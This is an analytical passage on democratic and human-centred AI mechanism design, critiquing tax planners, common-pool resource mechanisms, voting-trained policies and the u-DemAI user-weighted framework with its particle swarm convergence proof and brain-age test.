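In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to set income tax in a simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill. Low-skilled agents learn to gather and sell materials, while high-skilled agents learn to buy them and build. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal rate (the rate on the next coin earned) for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, all agents receive equal shares of the revenue.

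Agents and planner learn together. Each agent's reward is its own utility, which rises with its coins and falls with its labour. The planner's reward is a measure of social welfare, and its main version is equality multiplied by productivity. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a preprint of *The AI Economist*, give the formulas. If agent $i$ of $N$ holds $C_i$ coins, then

$$\text{eq} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini}, \qquad \text{gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |C_i - C_j|}{2N \sum_i C_i}, \qquad \text{prod} = \sum_i C_i$$

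$$W = \text{eq} \times \text{prod}$$

Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. The invented figures below show how the product behaves with four agents.

| Tax policy | Coins held | Productivity | Equality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10, 70 | 100 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Moderate | 15, 15, 15, 45 | 90 | 0.67 | 60 |
| Total redistribution | 12.5 each | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |

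The product favours the moderate tax, which gives up a tenth of output for a large gain in equality. Substituting the Gini formula into the product shows more exactly what the designers chose:

$$W = \frac{2}{N-1} \sum_{i<j} \min(C_i, C_j)$$

For every pair of agents, the score counts only the poorer one's coins, so the richest agent's coins have no weight. In the first row of the table, giving that agent another 1,000 coins would leave the product at 40. Its work still affects the score indirectly, because it pays tax and buys materials from the others. The score also ignores labour, so an agent that works twice as hard for the same coins counts the same. Nobody outside the research team had a say in these weights, though they may be defensible.

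Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second objective, an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to those with less money. The choice between the two objectives affects even the ranking of existing taxes. Among other baselines, they tested a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives optimal rates from the distribution of income and how strongly income responds to tax. The Saez tax always scored higher on weighted utility than a schedule based on US federal rates, but it often scored lower on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the welfare ranking of tax schedules depends on the social welfare function.

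The learned planner did best on both. With four agents, it beat the Saez tax by more than 12% on equality times productivity and by more than 8% on weighted utility. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. Zheng and colleagues count it as an advantage that "the designer is free to choose any policy objective". This freedom is convenient for research, but it also makes the AI Economist a clear case of expert-only specification, because the planner responds to the agents' behavior but they cannot change its objective.

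The tax schedule it learned differed from the usual ones. In the four-agent economy, marginal rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Zheng and colleagues call this neither progressive nor regressive, and say the simulations are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the rates.

In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues report that marginal rates in the original study exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% on lower incomes. They call this regressive and unlikely to be "politically palatable". David Parkes, who co-wrote the review, had also worked on the AI Economist. The rates alone exaggerate the burden on the poor, because everyone receives an equal share of the revenue. In the first version of the study, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), lower-skilled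 agents finished with more income under the learned schedule than under any of the alternatives. But people may reject a tax for reasons other than its effect on final incomes, and the training objective did not measure whether they would.

That first version did include a test with people in the United States, who played a simplified game without trading, in groups of four, for real money. They faced one of the learned schedules, nicknamed the "Camelback" for its shape, as well as the Saez tax, US federal rates and no tax. The Camelback did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity. In a second batch of games, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on weighted utility. Zheng and colleagues did not endorse the schedule for real economies. Their exit survey asked players about their strategy, why they had won or lost, and what had confused them. The players'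 behaviour thus tested how well the schedule met the researchers' goal, but the players did not vote on the schedule or the goal.

### A common pool managed for total surplus

A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a fishery, that people can use up if they take too much. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues turned this problem into a four-player game in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a mechanism offers some of it to each player, who returns part of the offer and keeps the rest. Returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which cannot recover if it reaches zero.

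If the mechanism offers the whole pool, the pool stays the same size when players keep about 29% of what they receive and return the rest, since $0.714 \times 1.4 \approx 1$. Starting from a full pool, the group then earns about 57 units every round, whereas keeping everything earns it 200 units once and ends the game. Each player still has a reason to keep more than 29% and let the others refill the pool.

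The researchers trained a neural network to maximise the total amount that players kept:

$$J = \sum_{t} \sum_{i} (e_{i,t} - c_{i,t})$$

where $e_{i,t}$ is the offer to player $i$ in round $t$ and $c_{i,t}$ is the amount returned. They called this total the surplus. Koster and colleagues chose it themselves and presented the change as an improvement on their earlier work. The previous system maximised votes, they wrote, whereas the new one "maximises actual long-term welfare of the group". This treats money as welfare and ignores who receives it. One player keeping 57 units a round would score as highly as four players sharing them.

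As in the voting study, the network trained with virtual players, which the team built from 537 games between people. Unlike the earlier network, it had a memory. The team compared it with three fixed rules from the formula

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

where $R_t$ is the size of the pool. With $w = 1$ everyone receives an equal offer, with $w = 0$ offers are proportional to what players returned in the previous round, and $w = 0.5$ mixes the two.

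Forty groups of people played under each of the four mechanisms, for 40 rounds unless the pool ran out. Under equal offers, only 5% of games reached the end. The mixed rule raised this to 30%. Under proportional offers, 60% reached the end, but never with all four players still active. A player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and could never recover. Under the trained network, 65% of games reached the end, and in more than half of those all four players were still active. The surplus was about 150% greater than under proportional offers, and the Gini coefficient fell from just under 0.4 to just over 0.2. Equality improved, although it was not part of the objective, because more active players kept the pool fuller.

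The network excluded players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was large. Koster and colleagues turned the second habit into a simple rule by letting $w$ depend on the size of the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R_t}{200}\right)^{22}$$

When the pool holds 200 units, the rule makes everyone an equal offer. The weight on equal sharing falls to about 0.32 at 190 units and about 0.10 at 180, so the rule is close to proportional unless the pool is nearly full. In a second experiment, this rule produced about as much surplus as the network, with less inequality. The team then trained a new network on the enlarged data and ran a third experiment with 80 groups per mechanism. The new network produced more surplus than the simple rule, but again with more inequality.

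Although the network scored higher on the researchers' objective, players preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. An objective based on players' approval might therefore have selected the simple rule.

The evidence for that is only suggestive, because each group rated just the mechanism it had played under, on a five-point scale, instead of voting between mechanisms. The groups also read different instructions. Players under the simple rule read how it would respond to a full or depleted pool, while players under the network read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may have preferred the simple rule partly because it had been explained to them. That would still be a reason to count their opinions, since people who live under a policy may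 care about understanding it, and total surplus does not measure that.

The new network seemed to work better as players gained experience. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row, and their surplus grew from the first game to the last under the network but shrank under proportional offers. The four experiments and the training data together involved 4,952 people, all from Britain or the United States.

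### HCMD-zero and elections between copies

Balaguer and colleagues again used votes and the investment game. The earlier network trained against the liberal egalitarian rule, whereas HCMD-zero (short for "human-centred mechanism design zero") starts from a random policy and trains only against itself. It repeats four steps.

The acquire step collects human data by having a group of four play two ten-round games with the same policy and endowments. Each player then votes for the game they preferred. The games differ only through chance variation in how people play. If the players happen to contribute more in one game and prefer it, their votes contain information about what a better policy should bring about.

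In the model step, the team trains virtual players on all the data collected so far. One network predicts contributions from the history of the game. A separate model predicts votes from 120 numbers, namely the endowment, contribution and payout of each of four players in each of ten rounds. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the game a score $s$. The probability of a vote for game A over game B is then

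$$p(A) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

The optimise step sets two copies of the policy against each other in simulated elections, and training adjusts the policy to win more virtual votes. This is self-play, a technique also used to train game-playing programs. Balaguer and colleagues limited training to 2,000 updates in every iteration except the last, which had 10,000, because a policy that changed too much at once would put the virtual players in situations unlike any in their training data. People changed their behaviour as the policy changed. The models from the second and third iterations predicted contributions in the fourth batch of data worse than the fourth model did, by 23.3% and 13.8% respectively.

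To test for convergence, every version of the policy so far competes with every other in simulation, and the process stops when the latest version no longer has a meaningful advantage. In a Condorcet cycle, an early version would beat a later one that had beaten the versions in between. Instead, later versions won steadily more votes against earlier ones, by shrinking margins, until the process stopped after seven iterations. Because these votes were simulated, they show that the policy had stopped improving according to the model, but not necessarily according to real people.

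The seven iterations used 1,656 participants in 414 groups and cost about $40,000. They produced 1,242 games, about a quarter of the 4,809 used for the earlier network, though some of those earlier games included dropouts, whose moves the software made at random. The policy became stricter with training. In one condition, where the three poorer players had 8 coins each and contributed only 2, a richer player who contributed nothing received about 17% of the fund at the fourth iteration and 6.1% at the seventh.

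In an election with new participants, HCMD-zero won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The earlier network had won 54.5%, but the statistical evidence for HCMD-zero's lead is weaker. Balaguer and colleagues report only that $p < 0.06$ after correcting for links between votes within a group. If people had no preference between the two policies, a result at least this lopsided could occur by chance in almost 6% of such elections, compared with the usual threshold of 5%. The paper does not give the number of voters, so readers cannot work out how precise the 54.3% is. In their review, Tacchetti and colleagues call the policy more popular than "strong baseline" policies devised by people, which is too confident for one comparison with this result.

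The experiment gives better support to a narrower claim, that self-play can reach roughly the same policy as training against a carefully chosen rival, with much less human data. Balaguer and colleagues also say that they make no assumptions about what people want. This is true in the sense that nobody wrote "equality" or "total income" into the reward. But the designers still fixed several things that shape which policy can win:

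- They designed the game and gave the policy no memory of earlier rounds. Players can vote only on policies that fit these limits.
- They chose the participants, whom they recruited through a crowdsourcing platform.
- They adopted one person, one vote. A mild preference counts as much as a strong one, and Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that majorities may dominate and that people may vote strategically.
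- They chose the form of the vote model, which limits the preferences that training can take into account.

The model scores each game with a weighted sum, and endowments are the same in both games, so they cancel out when the two scores are compared. An extra coin therefore changes the predicted odds of a vote equally for a rich player and a poor one, whereas the earlier study's formula gave a poorer player's coin more influence. A weighted sum also cannot represent a simple preference for equality. A voter with that preference would see another player's extra coin as good when that player is behind and bad when they are ahead, but a weighted sum must treat it as always good or always bad. If real voters think this way, the virtual voters will misrepresent them, and the policy will be trained on the wrong preferences.

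Starting from a random policy creates another problem outside the laboratory, because people have to live under the early versions. Balaguer and colleagues accept that their method suits only settings where it is safe to collect data under an unfinished policy. For real problems, they suggest ruling out harmful policies in advance or starting from a policy trained in simulation. At least one of these precautions would probably be necessary, and either would give designers back some of the choice over the goal.

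### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Later planners have mostly kept a goal that researchers set. *TaxAgent* (2025), which uses a language model to set taxes, again aims to improve equality without much loss of productivity. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, come closer to an election. Their economy contains up to 100 simulated workers, each a language model with a short biography based on US census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. A further language model proposes tax rates to maximise

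$$W = \sum_i \frac{u_i}{z_i}$$

where $u_i$ is worker $i$'s utility and $z_i$ is their income before tax. Dividing by income gives poorer workers more weight, much as in the AI Economist's second objective.

In one version, the workers vote at the end of each tax year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger, after reading a written platform from each candidate. Karten and colleagues report that these votes raised welfare further. But the workers choose only who sets the taxes, and the researchers still define success with their own formula. The voters are also simulated, so the entrepreneur's vote is a language model's prediction of how such a person would vote. The DeepMind studies trained their virtual players to imitate recorded human votes, but Karten and colleagues did not train their workers this way.

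*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) builds on the common-pool study, replacing the single pool with many small, overlapping ones. Each member of a network has a pool and shares it with their neighbours, so well-connected members draw on more pools. Cooperation fell to nearly zero under equal sharing and held at about 50% under proportional sharing, which had a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

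Oin and colleagues then reduced the planner's policy to a simpler rule, as the 2025 team had done. The rule protects members with few connections from running out of resources, rewards contributions from those in the middle, and redistributes resources that would otherwise build up around the best connected. All the players are simulated and change their behaviour according to a fixed formula instead of imitating people. The best-connected members have the most to lose from this rule but cannot object to it in the simulation.

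## Democratic AI defined as optimisation weighted by users

People can also influence an AI system's goal directly by stating how much each of the system's qualities matters to them. Zhang and Jiang (2023) built a mathematical definition of democratic AI on this idea in *User-Centric Democratization towards Social Value Aligned Medical AI Services*, presented at the AI conference IJCAI. They called their framework u-DemAI. They thought the lack of a clear definition had held the field back.

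In words, they define democratic AI as an AI implementation that "involves relevant people in the optimization of AI services" and so promotes social values that benefit communities. They generalised this definition from earlier proposals, including one for a decentralised market in AI services, from which they took the principle that everyone concerned should have the right to select the best service.

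The equations are more specific than the wording, which is so broad that it leaves open who counts as relevant and how much involvement is enough. A company that adjusts its product based on what customers click on could therefore claim to qualify. Zhang and Jiang also use "democratic AI" and "AI democratization" interchangeably, whereas Ovadya and colleagues distinguish control over a system from access to it.

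### Users' weights and the combined prediction

The framework describes a public online system where people upload models they have trained on their own data. The system tests each model and lists its performance. Users then pick the models they want, the kind of fairness they care about (by gender, age group or race, for example), and whether to favour accuracy, fairness or a balance of the two. In the test case, four services estimate a person's age from a brain scan, and doctors could use the estimate as an indicator of brain health.

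Let $m_k$ be the $k$-th measure of a service's quality, and let $\alpha_k$ be the weight that users give it. The combined measure is

$$F = \sum_k \alpha_k m_k$$

Users who care more about accuracy give that measure a larger $\alpha$, and a community more concerned with fairness does the opposite. The system can also combine several services. If $c_i^j$ is service $i$'s prediction for user $j$, and $w_i$ is the weight on that service, the combined prediction is

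$$c_D^j = \sum_i w_i \, c_i^j$$

For instance, if two services estimate someone's age as 30 and 40, and have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined estimate is 32.5. Finally, the system looks for the service weights that make $F$ as large as possible. Writing $w$ for the whole list of these weights,

$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{w} F(w, \alpha, c)$$

Users set the weights $\alpha_k$, which express what they want, and a computer finds the weights $w_i$, which determine how much the system relies on each service. Zhang and Jiang conclude that users have "full control" over how they use the services.

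These equations nearly fit the general template for democratic AI, in which a function $W$ combines every user's utility into one score. An option is a list of service weights, and user $j$'s utility would be

$$u_j(w) = \sum_k \alpha_{jk} \, m_k(w)$$

But the published formula uses $\alpha_k$ instead of $\alpha_{jk}$, so it has no index for the individual user and therefore no $W$. It works as written for a single user, or for a community whose members all have the same priorities.

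### What counts as a social value

In the test case, Zhang and Jiang measure accuracy by the average size of the error in years. To measure fairness across ages, they subtract each person's estimated age from their true age and calculate the Pearson coefficient between this difference and true age. The coefficient is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It is positive for a service that overestimates young people's ages and underestimates old people's. A coefficient near zero means that the difference does not steadily rise or fall with age.

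That is a narrow idea of fairness. Suppose a service tests equal numbers of people aged 20, 45 and 70. It underestimates age by five years for the youngest and oldest groups and overestimates it by five years for the middle one. Its coefficient is zero, although it treats the middle group differently from the other two. Users might prefer another measure, such as the largest average error for any age group, and the choice could change which service looks fairest.

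In principle, users choose from a list of such measures. In the test, however, Zhang and Jiang picked both measures themselves and "assume all users have" weights of 0.5 on each, so no user's stated priorities entered the calculation. The objective was therefore a score that the designers wrote, as in the formula for expert-only specification.

The published equations also leave some practical details open. The system maximises $F$, yet a good service has a small error and a coefficient near zero, so both measures need reversing before they go into the sum. If $E$ is the average error in years and $\rho$ is the coefficient, one natural way to do this is

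$$F = -0.5\,E - 0.5\,|\rho|$$

With this version, reducing the average error by one year would count as much as reducing the coefficient from 1 to 0. Equal weights would not make the two goals equally important, because one measure is in years and the other cannot exceed 1. Measuring error in months would make accuracy count for twelve times as much, so whoever chooses the units can affect the result as much as the users who set the weights.

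### Searching with a particle swarm

To find the best service weights, Zhang and Jiang use particle swarm optimisation, a search method from the 1990s inspired partly by flocks of birds. It is popular for problems where a computer can score any proposed solution but has no formula showing which direction leads to a better one. A "particle" is one candidate solution. With four services, it is a list of four weights, such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The search goes as follows:

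1. Place 300 particles at random positions and give each a random velocity.
2. Score every particle with a loss function $g$, for which lower is better.
3. For each particle $i$, record $y_i$, the best position it has visited so far.
4. Record $\hat{y}$, the best position that any particle has visited.
5. Update each particle's velocity and move it.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 100 rounds.

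The fifth step uses two equations. For particle $i$ and service $j$,

$$V_{ij}(t+1) = \omega V_{ij}(t) + \gamma_1 r_1 \big(y_{ij} - x_{ij}(t)\big) + \gamma_2 r_2 \big(\hat{y}_j - x_{ij}(t)\big)$$

$$x_{ij}(t+1) = x_{ij}(t) + V_{ij}(t+1)$$

Here $x$ is the particle's position, $V$ is its velocity, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. The first term is momentum, the second pulls the particle towards its own best position, and the third pulls it towards the swarm's best. Zhang and Jiang set $\omega$, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ all to 0.2.

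Suppose a particle gives one service a weight of 0.50 and has a velocity of 0.10. Its own best weight for that service is 0.40 and the swarm's best is 0.20. If both random numbers are 0.5, the new velocity is 0.02 − 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02, and the weight falls to 0.48.

Zhang and Jiang describe this search as emulating human behaviour in a community, with people's feedback in the loop. The comparison is misleading because the 300 particles are lists of numbers and do not represent 300 users. Once someone has fixed the $\alpha_k$, the computer can run all 100 rounds without further human input. Users' priorities can affect the search only through the loss function, which is presumably $-F$, though the published equations never connect the two. If users changed their priorities halfway through, the system would have to rescore the best positions it had recorded, because it had selected them using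 the old priorities.

### What the convergence proof covers

Zhang and Jiang claim "rigorous proof of the convergence of Democratic AI toward optimal social values". Their proof is a single limit, which describes where a particle ends up:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} x_t = (1-a)\,y + a\,\hat{y}, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma_2}{\gamma_1 + \gamma_2}$$

With their settings, $a$ is one half, so the particle converges to the midpoint between its own best position and the swarm's best. The loss function does not appear in this limit, so the particle converges even if the best positions found so far are poor.

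The limit comes from van den Bergh's *An Analysis of Particle Swarm Optimizers* (2001), a doctoral thesis. To derive it, van den Bergh holds $y$ and $\hat{y}$ fixed and replaces the random pulls with constants $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. The two update equations then combine into one:

$$x_{t+1} = (1 + \omega - \phi_1 - \phi_2)\,x_t - \omega x_{t-1} + \phi_1 y + \phi_2 \hat{y}$$

Its solution has the form $x_t = k_1 + k_2\lambda_1^t + k_3\lambda_2^t$. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ both have magnitude less than 1, the last two terms shrink to zero and the particle settles at $k_1$, a weighted average of $y$ and $\hat{y}$. Substituting the average size of each pull gives the limit above.

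The thesis also gives a condition for particles to settle, $\omega > \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2) - 1$. The u-DemAI settings easily meet it, since 0.2 is greater than −0.8. The particles also settle quickly. The average pulls are 0.1 each, so $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are about 0.72 and 0.28. If the best positions stayed fixed, a particle that starts at rest would on average cover about 95% of the distance to its resting point in ten rounds. Van den Bergh notes that the best positions are unlikely to stay fixed in a real search.

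So the proof shows that the particles stop, but not that they stop at a good point. Van den Bergh warns in the same chapter that the resting point may not even be a local minimum, a point better than everything close to it. The global minimum, the best point of all, is even harder to guarantee. *A Convergence Proof for the Particle Swarm Optimiser* (van den Bergh and Engelbrecht, 2010) repeats the limit, adds that "nothing can be inferred about the optimality of the point", and proves that the basic algorithm can fail to find a local minimum.

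Their counterexample has two particles whose weight for service A is 0.3 in both their current and best positions, with no velocity in that direction. They differ only in their weights for service B. Particles move only by momentum and by the differences between current and best positions, so the weight for A never changes in either particle. If the ideal weight is 0.6, they cannot reach it.

A swarm of 300 random particles is very unlikely to line up like this, and van den Bergh says using many particles makes the problem much rarer. Rass, Schmitt and Wanka also found the problem mainly in small swarms in *Explanation of Stagnation at Points that are not Local Optima* (2015). With standard settings, three particles could get stuck on a smooth bowl-shaped function of ten variables. The u-DemAI test had only four weights to find, so its swarm probably reached at least a local minimum.

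A more realistic danger is that the swarm settles on a local minimum and misses a better one elsewhere. With $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ at 0.2, each pull moves a particle at most a fifth of the way to a best position, so the swarm mostly contracts. A popular alternative sets $\omega$ to 0.7298 and both pulls to 1.49618, which can carry a particle well past a best position and into unexplored regions. Local minima would matter less if the objective were average absolute error alone, because that is a convex function of the service weights and every local minimum would also be global. Adding the Pearson coefficient removes that guarantee.

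Van den Bergh and Engelbrecht offer two fixes. If the best particle keeps sampling random points around itself, the swarm will eventually reach a local minimum for reasonably well-behaved functions. If the swarm also restarts from random positions whenever it settles, it will eventually find the global minimum, though this may take a very long time. For example, if good solutions occupy a tenth of the range of each weight, random guessing will find them on average once in 10,000 tries with four services and once in $10^{20}$ tries with twenty. Zhang and Jiang do not report using either fix.

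More recent theory has produced stronger results, but for modified algorithms. Huang, Qiu and Riedl (2022), in *On the Global Convergence of Particle Swarm Optimization Methods*, prove that a smoothed, continuous-time version gets close to a global minimum under certain conditions on its settings and starting points. Borghi, Huang and Kim (2026), in *Long-time Stability and Convergence of Particle Swarm Optimization*, analyse a version that moves in discrete steps, as real programs do, but it does not store each particle's own best position and it adds random noise at every step. Bianchi, Dragomir and Yesbay (2026), in *A continuous-time limit for particle swarm optimization*, keep the original rules for recording best positions but leave out momentum. They describe how this version behaves as its steps become very small but do not prove that it finds the optimum, and they write that the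 reasons for the method's success are still not fully understood.

The swarm may well have found good weights, but even a perfect search would only maximise $F$. The result is "optimal social value" only if $F$ represents what the community values, which is hardest to establish when its members disagree.

### Three users who disagree

Suppose a community of three users has to choose between two services. Service A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.5 on fairness, and service B scores 0.7 and 0.9, where higher is better. Two users care mostly about accuracy, and the third cares mostly about fairness.

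| User | Weight on accuracy | Weight on fairness | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Total | | | 2.22 | 2.34 |

A majority prefers A, but B has the higher total because the third user's preference is much stronger. Zhang and Jiang's definition has no rule for choosing between these answers. If everyone's weights were 0.5, as they assumed in their test, B would win by 0.80 to 0.70. That happens to agree with the total, though none of these users holds such weights.

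Adding up the scores gives the same result as averaging the users' weights first. The averages are 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for fairness, which give B 0.78 and A 0.74. Majority rule instead selects the service preferred by the median user, whose weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A developer might describe either method as using the community's typical priorities, but the two methods select different services.

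With only two measures, an odd number of users cannot produce a Condorcet cycle. If each user's weights add up to 1, users differ only in how much they favour accuracy over fairness, so as the weight on accuracy rises, support can switch between any two services at most once.

Adding a third measure removes this protection. Suppose the measures are accuracy, fairness by age and fairness by gender. Service X scores 0.9 on accuracy, Y scores 0.9 on fairness by age, and Z scores 0.9 on fairness by gender. Each scores 0.5 on the other two measures.

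| User | Weight on accuracy | Weight on age fairness | Weight on gender fairness | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | X, Y, Z |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Y, Z, X |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Z, X, Y |

Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so pairwise majority voting does not pick a winner. Adding up the scores does not pick one either, because all three services total 1.90.

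Summing also rewards exaggeration, as averaging people's ratings does. In the two-service example, the first two users could claim to care only about accuracy, reporting weights of 1 and 0. The totals would become 2.38 for A and 2.26 for B, so A, the service they prefer, would win. If the third user responded by claiming to care only about fairness, the services would tie at 2.30. Zhang and Jiang do not require the $\alpha_k$ to add up to 1, so users who report larger weights have more influence on the total unless the system rescales the weights.

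The framework can sometimes resolve this conflict by blending services. The errors of two services may partly cancel, so a blend can outperform both. If a blend of A and B scored 0.85 on both accuracy and fairness, the first two users would prefer it to A, and the third would like it almost as much as B. It would win both the majority vote and the total. But if the blend fell halfway between A and B, with 0.8 on accuracy and 0.7 on fairness, every user would still prefer their original favourite.

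People could also be allowed to use different services. Zhang and Jiang do something similar by finding separate service weights for three age groups, which they treat as communities. No single choice then has to suit everybody, although members of the same group may still disagree. This approach works better for accuracy than for fairness. A person can choose a service that is accurate for people like them, but fairness across ages depends on how the system treats many people, so nobody can obtain it by choosing only for themselves.

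### The reply to worries about non-experts

Zhang and Jiang developed the framework partly because they worried that people without technical training could undermine values that experts had carefully designed into a system. Inexperienced contributors might introduce unfair results, and the bias might be hard for companies to trace and expensive to correct.

This worry can refer to amateurs who build AI systems or to ordinary users who set a system's priorities. *Democratizing artificial intelligence is a double-edged sword*, a strategy+business magazine article, concerns the first group. It discusses tools from Microsoft, Amazon and Google that let people add AI to an application without knowing how to build a model, and argues that companies must manage this wider access carefully. The u-DemAI framework involves both groups, since people can upload models as well as choose weights.

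Zhang and Jiang first reply that highly qualified engineers also produce biased systems, and they cite an estimate that about 10,000 people in seven countries wrote all the world's AI code. They then argue that their definition and its mathematics give user involvement a clear basis, with guaranteed convergence. Finally, they point to their experiment, in which the combined system was more accurate and fairer than each of the four services and than earlier combinations designed by experts.

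The first argument is reasonable, but it shows only that expert control also has problems. The second relies on a guarantee that the cited proof does not provide. The experiment assigned the same equal weights to every user, so it may show that combining services works well, but it cannot show what happens when non-experts choose the priorities.

The framework's design suggests a better answer, which is to limit what each group can do. Amateurs may upload poor models, but the system tests every model, and the search should give a bad one little weight if the test data are good. Ordinary users decide only how much each measure matters, and technical training gives experts no special authority on that question.

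This protects the system from incompetence better than it protects users from one another. If the third user in the two-service example were the only elderly person in the community, majority rule would still select A, the less fair service. A minimum fairness score, such as 0.7, would rule out A, but somebody would have to choose that minimum, as in the investment game, and the definition includes no rule for choosing it.

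## The brain-age test of user-weighted AI services

Zhang and Jiang tested u-DemAI on four services that estimate people's ages from brain scans. They conclude that "non-expert users can consistently contribute to improving AI systems", but no users took part in the experiment.

In brain-age estimation, researchers train a model to estimate healthy people's ages from their brain scans, then apply it to other people. The brain-age gap is the estimated age minus the true age. *Disentangling Neurodegeneration with Brain Age Gap Prediction Models* (2025) gives the example of a 60-year-old whose predicted brain age is 70, a gap of +10 years. A large positive gap may be a sign of disease.

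Brain-age models usually overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms* attributes this to regression toward the mean. When a scan is hard to read, a model makes smaller errors on average by predicting an age near the middle of the range. A healthy 25-year-old may then appear to be ageing too fast, while a doctor may miss early decline in a 75-year-old. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Explainable AI Modelling on Brain Ageing*, Zhang (2025) calls this pattern ageism and warns that it could mislead doctors.

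### Scans, services and measures

The data were brain scans of 2,641 healthy people aged 16 to 90, taken from a 2019 brain-age competition. Their average age was 35.8, and relatively few were old. Zhang and Jiang trained the four services on 75% of the scans and tested them on the other 25%, from about 660 people. Three services were neural networks: GoogLeNet and ResNet, which are standard designs for analysing images, and a custom network. The fourth used support vector regression, an older machine-learning method. Zhang and Jiang trained all four themselves, although the framework is meant to let the public upload models.

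Each of three age groups (16–30, 31–60 and 61 or over) had its own service weights. Zhang and Jiang had good reason to separate the groups, because no single service was fairest at every age. The service whose errors varied least with age was GoogLeNet in the youngest group, the custom network in the middle group and ResNet in the oldest.

Let $y_i$ be person $i$'s true age and $\hat{y}_i$ the estimate. Zhang and Jiang reverse the usual sign of the gap, so $d_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$ is positive when the estimate is too low. Their accuracy measure is the mean absolute error:

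$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |d_i|$$

They use three measures of fairness:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(d, y)}{\sigma_d\,\sigma_y}, \qquad b = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(d, y)}{\sigma_y^2}, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (|d_i| - \text{MAE})^2}{n-1}}$$

The age correlation $\rho$ is the Pearson coefficient between gap and age. The slope $b$ is the steepness of the line that best fits the gap against age. The spread $S$ is the standard deviation of the absolute errors. For all three, a value closer to zero counts as fairer.

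Suppose a service estimates the ages of people aged 20, 50 and 80 as 24, 50 and 76. Its mean absolute error is 2.7 years, its age correlation is 1, its slope is 0.13 and its spread is 2.3. The spread measures how unevenly errors fall across individuals, which is a different kind of fairness from fairness across ages. Its formula does not use age, so the spread would stay the same if the two four-year errors fell on different people.

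### Results against single services and expert ensembles

Zhang and Jiang also compared u-DemAI with three ensembles, systems that combine several models, which they describe as designed by experts. Other teams built two of these, one from seven algorithms and one from simpler models. Zhang and Jiang had built the third, an "age-adaptive" ensemble, with colleagues. The thesis gives a fuller set of results:

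| System | Mean absolute error (years) | Age correlation | Slope | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 3.70 | 0.34 | 1.13 | 3.09 |
| ResNet | 3.92 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 3.87 |
| Custom network | 4.34 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 3.49 |
| Support vector regression | 5.19 | 0.55 | 1.39 | 3.86 |
| Seven-algorithm ensemble | 3.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 1.97 |
| Ensemble of simpler models | 3.76 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 2.83 |
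| Age-adaptive ensemble | 3.19 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| u-DemAI | 2.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.67 |

The overall slopes are probably per decade. A slope of 1.13 years per year of age would change GoogLeNet's gap by more than 80 years between ages 16 and 90, which is impossible with an average error of 3.70. The spread of 0.12 for the age-adaptive ensemble is also implausible, since it would mean that nearly everyone's error was close to 3.19 years. Elsewhere in the thesis, 0.12 is the standard deviation of that ensemble's average error across five rounds of testing, so Zhang may have copied the wrong figure. Even if the 0.12 is excluded, u-DemAI does not have the lowest spread, because the seven-algorithm ensemble scored 1.97.

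u-DemAI's improvement over the single services is probably real. Its average error was 0.71 years lower than GoogLeNet's, and its age correlation was 0.01, compared with 0.13 for the custom network. Its lead over the age-adaptive ensemble is much less certain. With about 660 people and a spread of 2.67, sampling error alone could move u-DemAI's average error by about 0.2 years in either direction, which is as large as the lead. Zhang acknowledges that the thesis has no significance tests.

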